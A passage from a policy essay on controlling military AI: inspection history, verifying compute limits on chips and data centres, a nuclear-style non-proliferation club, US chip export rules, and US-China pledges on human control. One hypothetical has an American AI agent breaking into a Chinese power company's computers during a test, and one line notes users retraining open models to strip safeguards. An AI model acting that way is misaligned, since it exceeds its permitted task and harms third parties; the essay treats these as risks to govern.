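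American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not put the regime at risk. They may be too confident about American intentions, but the case shows that a state that is complying can have good reasons to refuse full inspections, even though refusing makes it look guilty.

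Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could easily follow its progress. The same governments discussed limits on armies and aircraft but never agreed on any. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have worked, as they had in defeated Germany.

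Britain refused such inspections for itself because it had let its stocks of war material run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain's promise to protect it was worth little. The United States did not want Japan to learn about its defences in the Philippines. A state may therefore resist inspection to hide its weakness as well as its strength. China might not want American inspectors to find out how few advanced chips it has, or which ones it obtained despite export controls.

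During the Cold War, the United States usually asked for more inspection than the Soviet Union wanted. In 1964 the Americans proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with inspectors in both countries. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately doubted whether they could accept such inspections either. By the time of the 1972 missile agreement, both sides could count silos and submarines by satellite. The agreement limited those launchers rather than the missiles inside them, and needed no inspectors.

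Better satellites are probably not the whole explanation. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, an objection that inspectors could not have removed. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States, so a freeze suited it much better.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is the most encouraging case. Those missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not reliably find them. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that this would let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly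 to hide waste and incompetence. Governments can evidently overestimate the danger of inspection, and well-designed equipment can reduce it.

### Why AI may be harder to inspect than nuclear technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this problem worst. Nearly every military technology has civilian uses, but technologies differ in how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and in how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them, which is called integration. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are alike, and they learn more about other things in the process when the technology is widely used.

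Vaynman and Volpe apply this to 24 weapons technologies and the attempts to control them.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a treaty | Warships, armoured vehicles: treaties that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no treaties |

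They call the last combination a "dead zone". The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

Nuclear technology is difficult to inspect because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But inspectors in such a plant learn little about a country's tanks, ships or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but not that they would discover wider military weaknesses. The officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

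A treaty on military AI would require the leading states to open their own programmes to inspection. The 1987 missile treaty is a better precedent for this than the NPT, because the two strongest powers inspected each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that proposals for AI treaties often cite the IAEA's nuclear inspectors as a model, but the NPT exempts the nuclear powers from inspection, so it sets no such precedent.

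Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military will probably be hidden in its code. Armies and companies will also use AI for almost everything, so a state that reveals one algorithm may expose many other systems. They suggest limiting what states do with AI rather than what they possess, but other states could then respond only after a violation has done its damage.

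This is a forecast, not one of Coe and Vaynman's findings. They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, so AI is not among the 24 in their data. They also treat AI as a single technology, although the difficulty of inspection depends on the rule. If a limit applies equally to civilian and military systems, inspectors do not need to tell them apart. In Coe and Vaynman's example, the great powers between the world wars could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up cars and lorries.

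### Inspecting autonomous weapons

A treaty might ban drones that choose and attack people on their own but allow ones that a pilot directs. Both kinds may have the same frame, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. An inspector would have to examine the software on the drones an army uses, work out how it would behave in battle and make sure nobody changed it later. An update might take minutes, so an inspection would prove little about what software the drones were running a day later.

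The inspected state would reveal how its drones recognise targets, what confuses them and how they cope with jamming. An enemy could use this to design decoys. Factory visits would show how many drones the state could build in a war. Vaynman and Volpe add that these visits could expose commercial secrets, such as the design of power systems. China, with its large drone industry, might have more to lose from this than the United States.

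A treaty could require every attack drone to have a radio or cable link to a pilot, and inspectors could see whether the link was there. But a link doesn't prove that the pilot makes the decisions. Investigators could also study wreckage and recordings after a suspicious attack, though these might not show whether a person had approved the target.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are generally optimistic about checking AI agreements, but they rate detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today, and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are also pessimistic about cyber weapons, because states can develop and store them in secret and can often hide who carried out an attack.

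### Inspecting large training runs

A ceiling on training is easier to check because the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they were being used for. Satellite images and power records could help them find large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that the parties jointly watch the entrances, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at some missile plants, and install cameras to check that nobody adds or removes chips. It estimates that joint monitoring of the entrances would be feasible within two years.

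Counting chips would probably do little to reduce the United States' lead in computing power. China could learn how many chips American companies own and still be unable to make equally good ones. The locations of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, but satellites can already find many of the largest.

The lead in models is easier to lose. A model is a set of files, so a spy who copies them has the model itself and doesn't need to build anything. If inspectors or their equipment gave China access to the files of the best American model, a lead of several months could disappear in a day. The training methods are also valuable, because China could use them to get more out of its own chips.

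Inspectors may still need some information about what happens inside the chips to distinguish a forbidden training run from the many permitted jobs, such as answering the public's questions with an existing model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests doing this partly by slowing the connections between chips. Large training runs need chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would hinder them more than most other work.

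The same draft would let an international council remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify. A state that relied on those chips for its defence would have reason to refuse. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use emergency shutdown mechanisms as a weapon.

Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to include. A government could move forbidden work there if the treaty exempted them, but including them would mean letting foreign inspectors monitor computers that process some of the state's most sensitive secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centres away from other secret equipment. They also suggest studying whether inspectors could check data centres built into shipping containers before an army moves them to undisclosed places.

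### Checking what chips do without reading the data

Engineers are trying to build something that, like the sensor at the missile factory, would show only whether a state was breaking the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods for overseeing projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Method | How it could expose a violation | Main weakness |
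|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record what they have done | A state may not trust chips that its rival's companies made |
| Taps on the network | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | The declared work has to account for the electricity used | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
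| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| Spying | Agencies look for hidden projects | Other states may not be able to check the evidence |

Governments could start the last three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

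Harack and colleagues explain how a network tap could protect secrets:

1. A device in the data centre records the traffic between chips and calculates a short code from each piece of data. Anyone who later altered the data would get a different code.
2. The inspecting state receives the codes but not the data.
3. It later picks some of the codes and asks for the matching data.
4. The owner sends that data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Software there checks that the data matches the codes and that the work followed the rules, and reports only the result.

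*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, would restrict the movement of data even further by checking it in a sealed environment at the monitored site. It assumes that neither state will trust a processor made by the other, so each would repeat the calculations on its own minimal hardware and compare the results. The whole system is meant to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the computers it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

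Random checks could reduce the number of records inspectors need to examine. Suppose a forbidden training run leaves 300 suspicious records and inspectors examine a random 1 per cent of all records. The chance that they miss every suspicious one is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. But this works only if the records are complete. A hidden data centre would leave none, so states would still need satellites and spies to find it.

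False alarms could also be a problem, because a code might fail to match when hardware malfunctions as well as when someone cheats. If inspectors accept every excuse, cheating becomes easy, but if they treat every fault as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse. The working draft calls for tests to find common faults and an agreed procedure for investigating suspicious ones, but does not specify that procedure.

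Some parts of a system for checking compliance already exist. Data centres have security cameras, and several leading chips can run calculations on encrypted data that even the computer's owner cannot read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers physical inspections possible now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspections of data centres as relatively well established. It suggests using export controls to test methods that a treaty might need later.

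The parts that would protect a leader's secrets are much less mature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents only a schematic design for a device that would record a data centre's traffic. The neutral data centre is also still an idea. This may be why most proposals rely on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four use mechanisms built into the chips.

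Engineers also need to know what to check. Amodo, which is building verification tools, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. A tool that measures the size of a training run may be useless for checking whether a model has passed a safety test.

Harack and colleagues thought in July 2025 that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They expected new chip features to take several years, but thought external devices might take as little as several months. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing. The paper has both Chinese and Western authors, which is a hopeful sign,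 but governments have not committed to its ideas.

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic and Harack and colleagues are optimistic because they make different assumptions about whether a person or a machine reads the secret data. The leader will probably refuse if human inspectors have to read it, but R in Coe and Vaynman's model could be close to zero if a machine can read it and report only whether the state is complying. The optimists' design is plausible, but the United States would be risking its best models on equipment that Chinese experts would have strong reasons to attack, and China would face the same risk. Neither government is likely to accept that risk until the equipment has been through long adversarial testing.

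### Inspecting nuclear launch systems

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would affect far fewer computers, but inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret systems a state has. To confirm that no AI could order a launch, they would need to trace every route from the warning sensors to the missiles, including the backup routes for use after an attack. They would also have to return whenever the software changed.

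Those visits would reveal how launch orders travel, how long they take and which failures could stop them, all of which would help an enemy plan a disarming first strike. The leading state and its rival would both have strong reasons to refuse. A neutral inspection agency would not help much unless each state was sure that the other had not recruited any of the agency's staff.

The ban might work without inspectors, however, because most states have little need for AI in launch decisions and so would gain little by cheating. In the earlier example, if G falls from 40 to 10 while an attempt to cheat still costs 1 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the expected gain only equals the cost, so no monitoring is necessary. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would gain more, and its rivals would have trouble finding out whether it had built an automatic system. Governments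 also sometimes cheat even when they seem to have little to gain, as the Soviet Union did when it violated the ban on biological weapons.

Even without inspections, a promise would need a clear meaning. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work. A rule about nuclear launches alone would be easier to define, but a president could still start a nuclear war because of an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles, and the rule would not have been broken.

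## Whether the leading states could keep military AI from everyone else

The United States and China would not need to inspect each other's data centres under a treaty that restricted only other countries, as the NPT mostly did. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this kind of arrangement NPT+. A small club of states keeps the technology, stops others from getting it and agrees on rules for its own use. It also compensates the states it excludes, mostly by sharing the civilian benefits. A hospital in Kenya, for example, could send scans to a model in an American or Chinese data centre and get back a diagnosis without holding the model's files.

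The leading states can limit the spread of military AI to some extent without a treaty. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already coordinate their export controls on weapons and related goods through an informal agreement. But members of an informal group can only refuse to sell, while a treaty can also commit the excluded states not to build the technology themselves and to accept inspections to verify this.

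### Why a club may be easier to form than a cap

NPT+ protects the leading states' position, while a cap takes something away from them. NPT+ is also less dangerous for them if it fails. A leading state may suddenly find itself behind if a rival secretly breaks a cap. If one leading state secretly arms a friendly state under NPT+, the others have less to fear, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

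Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect a club to be easier to police. Governments can track goods that cross borders without learning much about the work inside a rival's laboratories. When the technology turns up somewhere new, only a few states could have supplied it. Members might need to share little beyond their military doctrines.

They still see three obstacles. One is that controls erode, because excluded states protest about the economic cost and companies inside the club want to sell to those states. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced CoCom, a strict system of controls on exports to communist countries, with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. Members of a club may therefore have to work harder to maintain its controls as the danger seems to recede.

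Members may also supply friendly states or stop contributing to the rewards and threats that keep other states compliant. The remaining obstacle is monitoring, which is probably harder for AI than for nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips.

### Chips, files and people

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Nobody can copy plutonium, and the plants that produce it are hard to hide, so inspectors can keep accounts of it. A policy brief from PRC Prague, a Czech peace research centre, points out that the ingredients of AI are more elusive and that computing power is the most tangible.

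| | Can the holder copy it? | Who can supply it | How it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | No | A few states with special plants | Secret plants, occasionally theft |
| Advanced AI chips | No | Mostly American designers and Taiwanese factories | Smuggling, or renting chips abroad |
| Model files | Yes, within hours | Any company that has trained a model | Companies publish them, or spies steal them |
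| Trained people | They can teach others | Universities in many countries | They publish, change jobs or go home |

Chips are in some ways easier to control than plutonium. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country that loses its supplier falls further behind, while stolen plutonium stays useful for decades.

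But smugglers can move chips, and companies do not always know where their products go. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted after 11 hours of questioning by Congress that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Nvidia has built software to help detect smuggling, but Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China.

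Model files are much harder to contain. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral published the files of Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). If each parameter takes up one byte, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes in total. That fits on a portable drive and in the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, so a single server could run the model. An intelligence agency would not need the additional servers required to serve the public.

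Other companies besides Mistral offer models for download, and the best come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) presents it as an American alternative to the Chinese models. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks, against 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. An excluded state can therefore get a capable model without espionage, smuggling or training its own. Many drones need even less; Russia's V2U, for example, uses a small commercial computer.

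Skilled people are the hardest part of military AI to withhold from other states. Even the nuclear powers could not keep expertise from spreading. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which later used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. AI researchers do not usually have to steal anything, because so many of the methods are published.

For now, then, a club could delay the spread of AI models but not prevent it. In Epoch AI's comparison of hacking ability, the best downloadable model matched the top closed models of six or seven months before, which gives a rough idea of the delay. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, the companies responsible have that long to fix them before anyone can download an equivalent. But such a delay is much less than the NPT aimed for, which was to keep most states from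 ever having the bomb.

A club could lengthen the delay by stopping companies from publishing their best models. Neither leading state seems to want this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models, and Huang told the Senate that they are important to "America's freedom to innovate". Chinese companies have released their own to win customers around the world, perhaps partly because they have too few chips to serve those customers directly.

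France would have to cooperate too. It gave up little by acting as if it had joined the NPT, since it already had nuclear weapons, but a ban on publishing models would hurt its best-known AI company.

Incomplete control could make things worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with limited computing power and serious enemies may be less willing to slow down for safety. If the club left such a state with too few chips to compete comfortably but enough to keep trying, the state might take more risks with the chips it had.

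### Controls aimed at China

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, but the main American controls on AI are aimed at China, the country whose cooperation a similar effort on military AI would need most.

The Biden administration began requiring licences for exports of certain advanced chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Commerce Department set out the conditions in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider each application for the H200 and similar or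 weaker chips on its merits, where they had previously presumed that they would refuse. To qualify, an exporter has to show that:

- sales to China will not delay any American customer's order;
- it will ship no more than half as many units of the chip to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has confirmed what the chips can do;
- the Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, to keep out anyone the rules forbid.

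If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, it can send at most 500,000 to China. The real ratio of computing power is more favourable to the United States, because American companies can also buy newer chips that China cannot. The bureau says it wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The cap resembles the battleship ratios of 1922, except that Washington set it alone and can change it at any time.

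Sales under the rule have not been steady. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the third quarter of 2026 but is no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, is meant to prevent this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Online retailers and social media companies may still rent chips to recommend products and posts.

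*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H200s by Nvidia's published specifications, far fewer than the largest training runs use. Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

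The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think smugglers use these countries to reach China. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but nobody enforced. That rule would have sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and controlled exports of some model files. Morrison Foerster notes that the special export category for those files is gone too. American policy has become stricter about chips and looser about models, although models spread more easily.

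China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two countries' leaders had agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

Export controls on a rival do not by themselves rule out a shared non-proliferation treaty. The Soviet Union signed the NPT even though CoCom restricted sales of computers and other advanced goods to it before, during and after the negotiations. But the Soviet Union could already build as many nuclear weapons as it wanted, whereas American chip controls restrict China's access to the technology that the club would manage. China would be helping to enforce a system that the United States was also using against it.

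The leading states also don't fear the same countries. The United States would like to keep military AI from Russia, Iran and North Korea, which China has less reason to fear. China would probably like to keep it from Japan and Taiwan, which the United States helps to arm. In principle, each could agree to restrain its own friends if the other did the same. The United States did keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, but in return it protected West Germany with its own, and China has never offered Russia anything similar.

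An American-led club without China would face the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the other superpower gains a client when one cuts off a state. Chinese companies already offer capable models to anyone who wants them, and would probably offer more chips abroad if they could make enough.

An older idea for getting a rival to join is to share the technology with it. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison recall that Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war in 1945, proposed sharing the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the three could prevent its spread. The United States did not share it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The NPT followed almost 20 years later.

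To make China a plausible member today, the United States would have to accept it as a permanent equal in law and probably relax some of the chip controls. It would not have to share its models, because China has its own. In return, China could offer to stop its companies from publishing their most dangerous models, which American officials already complain about. Such a trade might interest both governments, but the United States would lose part of its lead in chips, and neither government has proposed it.

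### What the excluded states would want

The club would have to decide which states to exclude before it could make them an offer. The NPT's test was simple: whether a state had exploded a nuclear device by the cut-off date, as five had. If the test for AI were training a model close to the frontier, the United States and China would pass and few others would. Russia would fail, and it would not agree to give up the drones it uses in Ukraine. If the test were fielding an autonomous weapon, Israel passed it in the 1990s and Russia probably passes it now. Several other countries could soon pass it too, and if the club admitted them all, it would keep little military AI from anyone.

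Excluded states would also need a larger reward than they did in 1968. In the earlier example from Verdier's model, building the weapon cost 4 and the nuclear powers had to provide rewards and penalties worth 6. If downloadable models reduce the cost to 1, the leading states have to provide 9. If inspectors also miss half the cheating, they have to provide 18.

The obvious equivalent of Article IV is access to AI over the internet, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. The club could also provide cheap computing power, training for engineers, and models for medicine and farming. Whether this is enough depends on whether a country can benefit from AI without holding the dangerous parts. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an NPT+ regime would be difficult or impossible to build if the economy needs the same chips as the most advanced military AI.

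A government that relied on this access would also worry about losing it, because a supplier can cut off access to a model in seconds during a trade dispute or a war. A country that has received a research reactor at least keeps the building, although it may need foreign fuel. A model's supplier may also be able to read what its users send. Downloadable models have neither problem and are free, so they make the club's offer less attractive as well as weakening its controls.

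The November chip rule is an example of access on a supplier's terms. An American company can receive advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence if the exporter reports the sale, but a Malaysian company needs a licence for the same chips. Malaysia had tried to cooperate by requiring permits, from July 2025, for anyone re-exporting American AI chips, but the United States put it on the list 16 months later. Other governments may conclude that helping to enforce the controls does not get them better treatment.

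It is even harder to find an equivalent for the American nuclear umbrella, which seems to have persuaded many states to join the NPT. A club could promise to defend its partners against AI-enabled attacks and give them early warning of software flaws its models had found. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause. But cyberattacks, unlike nuclear attacks, happen constantly and often leave doubt about who is responsible, so a promise to respond to all of them would not be believable.

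Ukraine is the most discouraging example. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Ukraine now depends on drones to make up for its shortage of soldiers. No assurance the club could plausibly offer would persuade it to stop improving its drones.

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have mostly talked about civilian AI, but their statements do not suggest much support for another treaty like the NPT. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the global South. African governments meeting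 in Kigali that April proposed a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent.

These governments are open to limits on military AI. In 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but they wanted it to apply to every country.

China has presented itself as the champion of this view. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping poorer countries develop civilian AI. China denounced the NPT but eventually joined it, so it could change its position on AI too. But it would lose some of the goodwill it has gained by opposing American controls.

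### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

Joseph Nye, who worked on nuclear non-proliferation in the Carter administration, wrote that the nuclear precedent "suggests some paths for AI", while acknowledging obvious differences between the two technologies. *Artificial intelligence and national security* (Nye, 2024) mentions the IAEA's inspections of civilian programmes and a 1978 agreement, reached despite the Cold War, in which the main nuclear suppliers restrained exports of their most sensitive technology.

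The 1978 agreement is a better precedent for controlling chips than the NPT. It needed only the suppliers' consent, and it included France, which had not joined the treaty. Even fewer countries make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. But the Soviet Union took part in the 1978 agreement, whereas China is the main target of today's chip controls.

Nye (2025) also responds to the complaint that such arrangements are unfair, arguing in *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* that most states accept some inequality in nuclear weapons because "anarchic equality" would be more dangerous. Nonproliferation policy has a strong foundation as long as countries are better off without a bomb than with one. It can work without perfect compliance, though once the norms begin to erode, the erosion may be hard to stop.

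Nye's argument explains well why Sweden signed the NPT. It is less persuasive for AI, because few countries would be better off without the technology. A bomb has only one use, so a government can renounce it without making its hospitals or factories any worse. For the argument to apply to AI, the club would have to separate the military uses that frighten a country's neighbours from all other uses, and then show those neighbours that the country had given up the frightening ones.

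AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues more broadly that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the nuclear analogy is conceptually flawed and could give people false hopes about controlling the spread of models. It adds that the analogy overemphasizes weapons. That last point matters less for military AI, but the others are strong, and the downloadable models of 2026 support them.

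The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* takes a position in between. It argues that policymakers can still learn from nuclear arms control if they take a broader view of it, including the norms that made nuclear weapons taboo. Citing the nuclear arms race, it also warns that unrestrained competition in AI will speed up the spread of unsafe technology. A taboo on military AI might survive even if the technology spread, because it would limit what governments are willing to do with it. But it would not keep anyone from getting the technology.

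### Keeping AI from terrorists

A more modest plan would exclude terrorists and other rogue actors instead of most of the world's governments. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on deterrence to restrain the superpowers, but argue that every nation has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. They propose to:

- keep track of advanced chips, by monitoring shipments and inventories and building in features that report a chip's location;
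- protect the files of the most advanced models from theft;
- have AI companies detect and refuse dangerous requests, much as companies that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

This avoids the biggest political problem with NPT+, because the United States and China could each gain from it without agreeing on which of their partners to restrain. It also has a legal precedent in Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2004. The resolution requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, and it is binding without ratification. The United States, China and Russia all voted for it, and none of them had to give up a weapon.

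Downloadable models are a problem here too. Protecting a model's files from theft does not help if the company publishes them, and a company cannot refuse requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. The remaining control, tracking chips, would make it harder for a terrorist group to train an advanced model but would probably not stop the group from running one on a rented server.

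A version of Resolution 1540 for AI could still require each state to secure its most dangerous models, decide which ones are too dangerous to publish, and punish chip smuggling. The limit on publishing would slow the spread the most, and it is the duty that American, Chinese and French companies would have the most reason to resist.

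## What the United States and China have promised each other about military AI

The United States and China have agreed on much less than a non-proliferation treaty. Since November 2024 their presidents have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military action. All three promises are political commitments, so neither country would break international law by ignoring them.

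### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also spoke of developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague to rule out anything specific.

In 2022 the United States pledged, with Britain and France, to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make the same pledge. The Lima wording is narrower, since it covers the decision but not the information behind it, such as a warning of incoming missiles.

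It is still the clearest of the three promises because it covers one kind of weapon and one decision, and both sides published it in nearly the same words.

### The incident channel, September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned follow-up as the two countries' first AI dialogue under the Trump administration. The results came out at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in late September.

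The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China's version, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout, although the White House had said both leaders agreed to use the new name.

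Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers during a badly designed test, Washington could use the channel to explain that this was not an attack before Beijing retaliated. But Washington could also use the channel to lie about a real attack, and Beijing would have little time to decide whether to believe the explanation.

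A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which might help.

### Human involvement in military action, November 2026

The third promise is the broadest and the least well documented. Almost everything known about it comes from Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

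AsiaOne quoted Bessent describing the promise in two ways. He first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version would affect many weapons. A Harpy drone makes a military decision when it picks out a radar and dives at it, and no human chooses the target. The later versions would probably allow this, since one drone attacking one radar is not a major operation. They might even allow a general to send out a thousand such drones, because a human would have launched the operation.

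Beijing published a different account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military AI. It presents the remark as Xi's own view rather than a joint commitment, whereas it records elsewhere that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

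| | Bessent's account | Xinhua's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the view | Trump and Xi | Xi |
| What it covers | Military decisions, or major military operations | AI in general |
| What humans should have | Involvement | Control |
| Status | An agreement | A proposal for cooperation |

Bessent may still be right, since Chinese summaries of such meetings are short and Xi may have said more than Xinhua reported. But the Trump administration had overstated an agreement with China before, or at least announced more than China would confirm. After the May summit, the White House reported that the two leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. In September China did publish a softer statement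 on Iran, saying that it should honour its own commitment not to develop nuclear weapons.

The safest reading is that Xi favours human control of AI and probably did not object to applying that principle to war, but that China has not publicly accepted Bessent's wording. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could publish a joint text there if they have one.

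### Promises open to other countries

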